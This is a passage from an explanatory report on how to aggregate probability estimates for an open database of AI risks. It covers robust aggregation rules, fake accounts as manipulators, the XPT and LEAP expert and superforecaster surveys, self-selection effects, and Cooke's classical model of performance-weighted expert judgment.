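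Copied AI answers can make a crowd's estimate less accurate than it would be without them. Suppose 100 contributors have equally large errors. Forty work independently, while 60 paste in answers from one AI model, and the errors of those 60 correlate at 0.9 with each other but not with the rest. With equal weighting, the crowd's average is only as accurate as that of three independent contributors, because the AI model's answers get 60 percent of the weight. If the operators counted the 60 as a single contributor, the average would be as accurate as that of 41 independent contributors. Equal weighting is therefore a poor choice when the operators know that a group shares a source.

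Such groups are hard to find. Spiro tested whether Metaculus forecasts shifted toward the AI models' answers after ChatGPT appeared, and detected no shift beyond what the true outcomes explained. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are more skilled than the likely visitors to an open database. Operators can estimate the overlap when contributors have answered many questions with known answers. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, did this for 85 people and 180 questions. They got better Brier scores than with methods that assume independence, which were overconfident. When there is less data, *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* recommends estimating a single correlation for everyone, since that adds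 less error than estimating one for each pair.

### What a rule can guarantee without knowing the contributors' evidence

Operators of an open database often have only the contributors' estimates. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) examines what an aggregation rule can guarantee in that situation. In its model, the experts are honest, start from the same initial probability (the prior), see different evidence and update correctly. The operators know neither the prior nor the evidence. A rule's regret is how much worse its expected Brier score is than that of someone who has all the evidence and knows what it means. The rule's guarantee is its regret in the worst case.

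Always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, so its regret can never exceed 0.25. Without further assumptions, no rule guarantees anything better. To see why, suppose two people each see one of two coin tosses, and the event happens if the tosses differ. Each person rightly says 50 percent, whatever their own coin shows. Together they have enough information to know the answer, but both estimates are 50 percent whether or not the event happens.

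Stronger assumptions help a great deal when there are only two experts. Suppose one expert knows everything the other knows and more, but the operators cannot tell which is which. The arithmetic mean then has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, which occurs when one expert knows nothing and says 50 percent while the other knows the outcome and says 0 or 100, leaving the mean 25 points off. Arieli and colleagues found a rule that cuts the worst-case regret to 0.0225, and proved that no rule can do better. It weights each estimate p in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which favors estimates near 0 or 100 percent, and uses a milder version when the estimates are more than 40 points apart. For estimates of 50 and 10 percent, it returns about 21 percent, compared with a mean of 30 percent.

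If the two experts have separate evidence instead, the difficulty is the unknown prior. Say both report 25 percent:

| Both experts started from | What each expert's evidence did | Right combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Raised the probability | 50% |
| 25% | Nothing | 25% |
| 50% | Lowered the probability | 10% |

Arieli and colleagues' rule for this case guesses the prior by averaging the two reports, and has a regret of at most 0.0260. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) reduces this bound to just under 0.0226 with a simple formula that combines log odds. No rule can guarantee a regret below about 0.0225, so the problem is nearly solved for two honest experts with separate evidence.

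Arieli and colleagues proved that any rule for combining the estimates of n experts has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4 − 3√(log n / n), even if all the experts have independent evidence of the same quality. As the crowd grows, this bound approaches 0.25, the regret that the operators could get by ignoring everyone.

The proof uses different situations that produce identical reports. In one, the prior is 50 percent and the event will happen, while in another, the prior is 70 percent and the event will not happen. With suitable evidence, a quarter of the experts say 25 percent and three quarters say 75 percent in both situations. More experts only make this pattern clearer. Someone who knew the prior could infer the outcome from the pattern, but the operators don't know the prior. Arieli and colleagues add more situations until almost every pattern of reports is ambiguous in this way.

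The theorem is less of a problem for a risk database than it sounds. With natural logarithms, the bound is above zero only for crowds of about 1,000 or more. The bound also describes the worst case, measured against someone with perfect knowledge of the evidence, so it does not show that averages usually do badly. The practical lesson is that knowing the base rate helps a lot, so operators could publish how often similar events have happened or ask contributors what probability they started from.

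Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, calculated how much it helps to know the prior. They assumed that each further expert's evidence adds less than the last, which rules out cases like the two coins. With five experts, the arithmetic mean guarantees 33.6 percent of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the evidence could achieve. No rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36 percent, so plain averaging is close to the best such rule. If the operators know the prior, they can guarantee 41.2 percent by moving the average further from it, which is called extremizing. Extremizing makes sense when contributors have separate reasons for departing from the prior. If they all copied one source, the average already contains everything they know, and extremizing would exaggerate it.

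A record of settled questions can also remove much of the difficulty, but not always. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, proved that operators who see each outcome can often learn the best rule for combining forecasts. In an exception they give, one expert sees the first two of three clues and the other sees the last two. If the middle clue contradicts the outer ones, both experts say 50 percent, although the right answer is 25 or 75 percent depending on which way the clues point. The operators could not tell these cases apart using the forecasts alone, however long the record.

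*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, July 2026) combines whole experts instead of single forecasts, describing each expert by what they would say in every situation. In an example with three equally likely situations, the first expert cannot distinguish situations 1 and 2, and says 30 percent in both and 70 percent in situation 3. The second says 10 percent in situation 1 and 60 percent in the other two. If both are calibrated, the probability must be 10 percent in situation 1 and 70 percent in situation 3. Situations 1 and 2 average 30 percent, so the probability in situation 2 must be 50 percent. The combined expert gives these three probabilities, and is calibrated and more informative than either original expert. Averaging the two experts' forecasts would instead give 20, 45 and 65 percent.

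Tang and Zhang proved that a computer can find such improvements efficiently if the combined expert may randomise its answers. If it must always give the same answer in the same situation, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The approach also needs calibrated experts and a full description of how each one responds, which operators do not have for strangers. An automated program comes closest to meeting these requirements because operators can run it on many cases, but they would still have to establish that it is calibrated.

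### When some contributors are manipulators

The results so far assume that contributors are honest, and a manipulator could exploit some of the rules. Under the two-expert rule that favours extreme estimates, someone who answers 0.01 percent gets 98 percent of the weight when the other expert honestly answers 50 percent.

Rules for combining estimates differ in their breakdown point, the share of bad estimates they can tolerate. For a quantity without an upper limit, such as losses in dollars, the arithmetic mean of a large crowd has a breakdown point of zero, because one absurd estimate can move it by any amount. A trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest of n estimates can tolerate a share of k/n, and the median can tolerate any share below half.

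For probabilities, the arithmetic mean is safer from manipulation than the geometric mean of odds, since manipulators who hold 20 percent of the accounts can move it by at most 20 percentage points. With the geometric mean, in the example of ten honest estimates, an eleventh account that puts the chance of the harm not happening at one in a trillion raises the pooled estimate from 5.2 to 47 percent. If the operators accept only answers from 1 to 99 percent, that account can raise it to at most 9.8 percent.

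The next table adds fake estimates of 90 percent to those ten:

| Aggregation rule | Ten honest estimates | With three fakes | With eleven fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.1% | 27.0% | 51.0% |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 6.25% | 23.6% | 51.6% |
| Trimmed mean (k = 3) | 5.25% | 10.9% | 53.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.2% | 15.2% | 44.3% |
| Median | 5% | 8% | 90% |

Three fakes more than triple the mean, but they move the median only from 5 to 8 percent, which is still an honest contributor's answer. Trimming one estimate from each end helps little, because two fakes remain. With eleven fakes, the manipulators hold a majority and can set the median to any value they choose, while the mean still partly reflects the honest estimates. The median is therefore the best of these rules against a small group but the worst against a majority, so it depends on other measures to keep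 the share of fake accounts low.

A minority can shift the median despite its high breakdown point. Six fake accounts among 16 would raise the median from 5 percent to 12.5 percent. A minority can move it further when honest contributors disagree more, and they often disagree widely about AI risks.

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, worked out which rule is best when up to k of n experts are hostile. Each expert gives one of two reports, "high" or "low". The honest experts are equally accurate but may share errors, and the hostile ones know the truth, see everyone's reports and can coordinate. The best rule depends on how the operators measure error:

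- For absolute error, it is the trimmed mean that drops k reports from each end.
- For squared error, on which the Brier score is based, the result stays at a low value until more than k experts say "high", then rises in a straight line, and levels off once n − k do. The two end values depend on the prior and the experts' accuracy.

Both results hold only while the share of hostile experts is below a limit. Let a be the chance that an honest expert says "high" when the event will happen, and b the chance when it will not. For squared error, the limit is the smaller of a/(1 + a) and (1 − b)/(2 − b). If honest experts are right 80 percent of the time either way, this limit is 44 percent. The limit for absolute error also depends on the prior, and is 37.5 percent for a prior of 50 percent.

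Absolute error is a bad measure for rare events. With the same experts and a prior of 10 percent, no share of hostile experts is small enough to satisfy the condition, and the best rule is to answer zero whatever the experts say. A risk database should therefore use the squared-error result. Suppose 20 of 100 such experts may be hostile. Guo and Kong's formula then gives 3.9 percent if 20 or fewer say "high", and 23.4 percent if 80 or more do. A single expert known to be honest who says "high" would justify 31 percent. The crowd's estimate is lower even when all 100 say "high", because some may be lying and the rest may all have made the same mistake.

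To use this formula, the operators need the prior, the experts' accuracy and an upper limit on the number of manipulators. Guo and Kong proved that if the operators know only the prior, the best worst-case answer is to repeat it and ignore the reports. If they know none of the three, the best worst-case answer is 50 percent. Misjudging the number of manipulators is less serious, because the trimmed mean's extra loss grows roughly in proportion to the error.

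### The price of robustness

Protecting against manipulators reduces accuracy when there are few of them. Guo and Kong tested their squared-error rule on 100 image-recognition models plus some hostile ones. It did best when the hostile models always opposed the majority. When only a few models were hostile and they answered at random, plain averaging did better because the robust rule was too conservative.

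The loss of accuracy is greatest when one contributor knows much more than the rest. Guo and Kong give an extreme case in which experts report the probability of an event. One expert knows that the event will happen and says 100 percent, the others know nothing and say 50, and a single manipulator says 0. If the event were not going to happen, the informed expert would say 0 and the manipulator 100, so the operators would see the same set of numbers. They can do no better than to estimate 50 percent, however many honest but uninformed people take part.

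A milder version could easily occur in a risk database. In the ten-estimate example, suppose the person who said 30 percent works at an AI company, has seen an unpublished test result, and is right. The median stays at 5 percent and the trimmed mean drops the estimate, just as they would if that person were a manipulator. The arithmetic mean gives the estimate a tenth of the weight, whether or not it is honest.

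If two contributors both estimate 30 percent but only one has a test result, no formula can distinguish them by their numbers. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* proposes combining group members' evidence rather than their probabilities alone. For a database, this would mean asking contributors for their reasons and sources as well as a number. An editor could then check the 30 percent estimate against the test result, if the contributor is able to share it.

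## Surveys and tournaments on whose estimates to trust

An editor who cannot check the reasons behind an estimate can still consider who gave it. Most contributors have no track record, but many could describe themselves as AI researchers, proven forecasters or ordinary users. If one of these groups were reliably more accurate, the operators could use these descriptions in place of a track record.

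Doubts about expert forecasts go back decades. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. It also gives a reason to expect more of AI researchers, because long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been quite regular, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. That regularity helps with forecasting AI's capabilities, but less with forecasting harm, which has no comparable trend line.

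### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, discussed them in teams, and could win money for persuading others.

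According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions. Their estimates did not converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The groups differed most on AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were 12 percent among AI experts and 2.1 percent among superforecasters, and for extinction 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

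Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

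The experts were an unusual sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Also, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The sample may therefore have favored experts who already cared about extinction.

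People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This is a problem for a database in which contributors choose which entries to rate. If anxious people rate one entry and relaxed people rate another, the ranking of the two risks partly reflects who rated them. The operators could also ask everyone to estimate the same few risks, to see who gives high numbers for everything.

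### What the settled questions showed

Superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a gap that chance could explain. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. Some of that difference may reflect effort, since the participants had signed up for months of work.

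The overall tie hides differences between subjects. On AI, the specialists were clearly ahead:

| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
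| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters came closer than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

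In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. The AI specialists may have done better because they knew more, or because they were optimistic about their own field and progress happened to be fast. Four questions are too few to tell which, especially since the same surge in language models determined the outcomes of all four.

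Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. In this tournament, combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the two groups would have. The median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups of participants.

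### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the US public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The team listed the people policymakers would be likely to consult, invited them, and weighted the answers so that the respondents resembled the original list.

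The weighting left the main results unchanged, but it can correct only for characteristics that the team could observe, not for how worried people were before they agreed to take part. Only about 7 percent of the people on the team's expanded lists completed a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, names selection, question framing and anchoring on earlier numbers as the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may at least help separate real changes of mind from noise.

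In May and June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among members of the public.

The superforecasters had been much less worried than the experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller harm. The threshold is far lower than in the 2022 questions, AI has advanced a great deal since, and the institute recruited its experts differently, so nobody can say which change mattered most. But an operator who had decided in 2022 that superforecasters give low numbers and adjusted for it would have made this estimate worse.

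Estimates for much larger disasters depended heavily on the assumed speed of AI progress. The panel considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The median expert gives this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid. Two contributors to a database could therefore disagree only about the speed of progress and still submit estimates that differ by a factor of five, so the entry needs to specify which speed to assume.

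LEAP pays participants partly for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule, but its reports on these waves compare the groups' forecasts, not their scores. One early indication comes from the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts of the task length AI will complete with an 80 percent success rate at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

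Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two groups' forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. All three groups' forecasts were probably too low by a similar amount, so weighting them differently would not have helped much.

The same survey repeated an earlier question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the superforecasters ended almost where the experts had started. This fits the idea that specialists notice changes in their field sooner, though both groups could still be wrong about 2040.

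Some LEAP questions will never directly test knowledge of the world. For instance, the question about artificial general intelligence asks when more than half of the panelists will agree that it exists, so a good answer requires predicting their opinions. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error in how it had presented one.

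### How far self-selection can move an average

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Beforehand, these attendees put the probability of AI-caused extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 50.5 percent on average. Researchers who answered a similar question for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent.

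Several differences weaken the comparison:

- The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. The researchers' question did not.
- Attendees picked one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The lowest possible answer was therefore 2.5 percent, while researchers could enter any number.
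- More than two years passed between the surveys, and AI improved considerably in that time.
- The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researchers had chosen careers in AI, which might incline them towards lower estimates.

Three surveys used identical wording for a second question, so comparing them shows self-selection more clearly. Before the talk, 93 percent of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So did 70 percent of US voters in a 2023 poll, but only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The different dates are unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

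An open database is prone to this kind of selection. Suppose 34 researchers, the smallest number who rated any risk in the MIT Delphi study, have given an entry a mean of 16.2 percent. If the 89 attendees then follow a link from the event page, the mean rises to 41 percent, even though nobody has lied or opened a second account. Using the median would not prevent the problem, because the attendees outnumber the researchers.

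### Credentials and confidence

Dividing experts by profession does not clearly make it easier to tell whose estimates to trust. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Individual experts disagreed far more than these groups did. A quarter of them predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted less than 10 percent.

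Citation counts measure prominence. LEAP used them to screen some people whom panel members had recommended, requiring more than 1,000 citations, or 300 for students and junior researchers, unless the person qualified in another way. This is a sensible way to identify people policymakers would consult, but citation counts have no demonstrated connection to accuracy. Murphy and colleagues note that in one earlier survey, the people who replied had fewer citations than those who did not, and that lower counts were associated with different views on when human-level AI would arrive. Weighting by citations would therefore have changed that survey's estimate, with no evidence that the new estimate was better.

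There is even less evidence on ratings by colleagues. LEAP could provide some, because its members recommended 172 further people. Once enough questions have resolved, the institute could check whether those people forecast better than the rest of the panel.

Stated confidence looks like a poor substitute for skill. At the Harvard event, attendees rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.72 to 3.02 after about an hour of talk and discussion. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among those who had known little about the subject, and 60 percent of them also raised their estimates of the risk. They may have learned something, but Kestin and Soares had no outcomes to compare the answers with, and a persuasive speaker can raise confidence whether or not the argument is correct. A database that weighted answers by confidence would give newcomers more weight just after someone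 had persuaded them.

The label "AI forecaster" can be a poor guide to a contributor's skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on Metaculus between professional forecasters and AI programs. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a difference well within chance, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind. The label fits both teams, so only the programs' scores could distinguish them. Calibration questions could provide such scores for human newcomers.

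### Specialists, forecasters and distant harms

The case for trusting specialists is that they know how developers train AI systems, which safeguards fail and what laboratories are likely to try next. In the XPT, they also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the advances that later happened. Superforecasters have shown their skill repeatedly, but mostly on geopolitical questions. Whether an AI system causes a catastrophe also depends on governments, armies and hospitals, where AI researchers may have no special expertise.

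Each group is therefore more credible on a different part of the question, and a database could ask each to estimate only that part. Suppose specialists put the chance that AI will be able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen at 40 percent, and forecasters put the chance of a major attack, if it can, at 5 percent. Multiplying the two gives 2 percent, and a reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute. This method still relies on labels, but less than using a single weight for every question would.

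In the XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The best short-term forecasters did not favour one side, so their scores do not offer a way to choose between the groups. Forecasting skill may still carry over to long-term questions, but nobody can check this yet because the right answers are unknown. Similarly, members of LEAP's public panel who had forecast well in other studies expected about as much AI progress as members who had forecast badly.

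There is good reason to doubt that the skill carries over fully. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly settled within two years. Assuming that little will change works well over such periods, as the success of the no-change algorithm in the XPT suggests, but the same habit could cause large errors about an event with no precedent. Even very large crowds may have trouble with the most important questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. AI programs now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to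 learn how that success declines on less traditional ones.

Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. If humanity survives to 2100, the AI experts' estimate of 3 percent would have a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent a score of 0.00001. Survival would shift the odds between the two estimates by a factor of only 1.03, and after extinction nobody would be left to score them. A hundred independent risks of the same size would distinguish the estimates much better, but no such set of resolved questions exists for extinction. If 3 percent were right for each risk, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one occurred, compared with 32 percent if 0.38 percent were right.

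### Reporting the groups separately

If the evidence doesn't justify a particular weight for any label, the operators can publish a separate figure for each group, as LEAP does. Suppose everyone gives their group's median for the major AI harm event, so that 100 experts answer 62 percent, 20 superforecasters answer 70 percent and 1,000 members of the public answer 35 percent. The mean of all 1,120 answers is 38 percent and their median is 35 percent. Giving each group a third of the weight produces 56 percent. The first two figures mainly reflect how many members of the public took part, and the third depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Publishing the three group medians side by side avoids both problems and shows that the two groups with some claim to special knowledge are fairly close.

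The operators would have to verify the labels, or a manipulator could tick "expert". The median of a small group is also easier to shift, and some readers will quote whichever group's figure suits them. A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree or how uncertain each of them is. In LEAP, each of these accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts. Publishing the quartiles as well would show at least the disagreement.

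Reporting the groups separately also gives the public a role that does not depend on forecasting skill. Whether losing privacy is worse than losing money is a question of values, and a good Brier score does not qualify anyone to answer it for others. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. The groups may disagree partly about facts and partly about what counts as a benefit, and averaging their answers would hide both disagreements.

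Contributors' exposure to AI risks also matters. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the MIT Delphi study, reports that the experts considered AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to these risks, and that the people most responsible for dealing with the risks are not the most vulnerable. Someone who was wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system may know about a failure that no specialist has recorded. A database can ask that person what happened and how serious it was without also asking how likely it is to happen to a million others.

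## How Cooke's classical model turns test answers into weights

Labels such as "expert" do not show how accurate an individual contributor is, but a test might. The mathematician Roger Cooke began developing the classical model at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Analysts who use it give experts a short test of questions with known answers, then use the results to set each expert's weight. They have applied the model to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

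### Three numbers per question

The test is a set of calibration questions. *Elicitation in the Classical Model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) specifies that these come from the experts' own field and that the experts must not know the answers. The experts also answer the questions of interest in the same format.

Each question is about a quantity, and the expert gives its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For example, an expert might answer 60, 90 and 150 when asked how many incidents a public database will record next quarter. The expert is then assigning a 5 percent chance that the number is below 60, a 50 percent chance that it is below 90, and a 95 percent chance that it is below 150.

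The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. To build a full distribution, the model spreads each probability evenly over its interval, as Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Analysts close off the outer intervals by setting a background range. They take the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if they know it, and usually extend it by 10 percent at each end.

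### Statistical accuracy

The model treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis: the truth falls into the four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), independently for each question. After N questions, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true answers that fell into each interval. The gap between these shares and the expected ones is:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

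An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the hypothesis is true, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value of this likelihood-ratio test:

accuracy = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I(s, p)

In other words, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this bad through luck alone. With ten questions:

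| True answers in the four intervals | I(s, p) | 2N × I(s, p) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.311 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a score of 1 would require half an answer to fall into each outer interval. An expert needs at least 20 questions to reach 1. With ten questions, the score drops quickly as more answers fall outside the expert's 90 percent ranges, from 0.83 with two outside to 0.10 with four and 0.002 with six.

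Moderate differences in this score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that four of one expert's medians were exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the second interval, so this expert's counts across the four intervals were 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the accuracy score was only 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the other expert. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good, though 73 percent of 322 experts in studies from before 2006 scored below that. The weights still use the exact scores, so the expert with four perfect medians would get about half as much credit for accuracy as the other.

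### Informativeness

Experts could catch most true answers by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also rewards narrow ones. Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of the background range that the four intervals cover. For one question:

informativeness = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The expert's overall score is the average of their scores on the calibration questions. On a background range from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The true answer can affect the score only by widening the background range.

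Other people's answers can also stretch the range, which is a weakness in an open database. If someone submits an absurdly high percentile that extends the range from 100 to 10,000, the two scores become 4.87 and 5.48, and the narrower answer's advantage shrinks from more than double to about 13 percent. Operators can prevent this by fixing the range in advance, as analysts can do for percentages.

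### From two scores to one weight

An expert's weight is proportional to:

accuracy × informativeness, if accuracy is at least the cutoff α, and zero otherwise

Suppose a careful expert's intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers, with an informativeness of 1.2, and an overconfident expert's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, with an informativeness of 2.0. Multiplying each expert's calibration score by informativeness gives 0.83 × 1.2 = 0.99 for the careful expert and 0.0018 × 2.0 = 0.0036 for the overconfident one. The careful expert gets 99.6 percent of the weight without a cutoff, and all of it with a cutoff of 0.05. The overconfident expert cannot make up the difference by giving even narrower ranges, because that would take an informativeness of about 550, and the highest among the 322 experts was 3.81.

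The combined distribution for each question of interest is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. There are several versions of the weights:

- Global weights use each expert's average informativeness, so an expert has the same weight on every question.
- Item-specific weights use the informativeness of the expert's answer to the question at hand. Experts can lower their own weight on a subject they know less well by giving a wider range.
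- Optimised weights, which can be global or item-specific, choose the cutoff by trial. Analysts try each expert's accuracy as the cutoff, score the resulting combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff that gives the highest product of accuracy and informativeness.

Item-specific weights are risky in an open database because, unlike with global weights, a manipulator who has passed the test could gain weight on one risk by giving an extremely narrow range for it.

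Optimised weights can leave one person in charge. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports a study of invasive fish in Lake Erie, with 11 experts and 15 calibration questions. These were three of the experts:

| Expert | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Share without a cutoff | Optimised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
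| 4 | 0.761 | 0.856 | 0.651 | 19% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.615 | 1.086 | 0.668 | 19% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.528 | 1.288 | 0.680 | 20% | 0% |

Experts 8 and 9 had higher products than expert 4, but the cutoff depends only on accuracy, and expert 4 was the most accurate. On a panel of named scientists, analysts can defend this result and recalculate it without expert 4. An open database with the same result would give one account complete control of its published figures, even though the test does not measure that person's motives.

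Expert 8 answered only 11 of the study's 15 questions. High scores are easier to get with fewer questions, so the analysts set N to 11 for everyone. The problem is worse if contributors can choose how many questions to answer. Someone who answers a single question gets an accuracy of 0.66 if the true value falls between their 5th and 50th percentiles. A database would need to require the same minimum number of answers from everyone before giving them performance weight.

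### Why honest answers pay in the long run

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that experts expect the highest score over enough questions only if they report what they believe. An honest expert expects 2N × I(s, p) to stay small, however many questions there are. The expected accuracy is about 0.5, since a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the hypothesis is true. For an expert who misreports, 2N × I(s, p) grows roughly in proportion to N, and the accuracy falls towards zero. Giving narrower ranges cannot make up for this, because the proof assumes limits on how much informativeness can multiply the score.

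For example, suppose an expert deliberately gives ranges that are too narrow, so that 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent of true answers fall into the four intervals. If the test results match those shares exactly, the expert's accuracy is 0.83 after ten questions, 0.03 after 100 and 0.0005 after 200. A ten-question test therefore gives much weaker protection than readers might expect from the proof.

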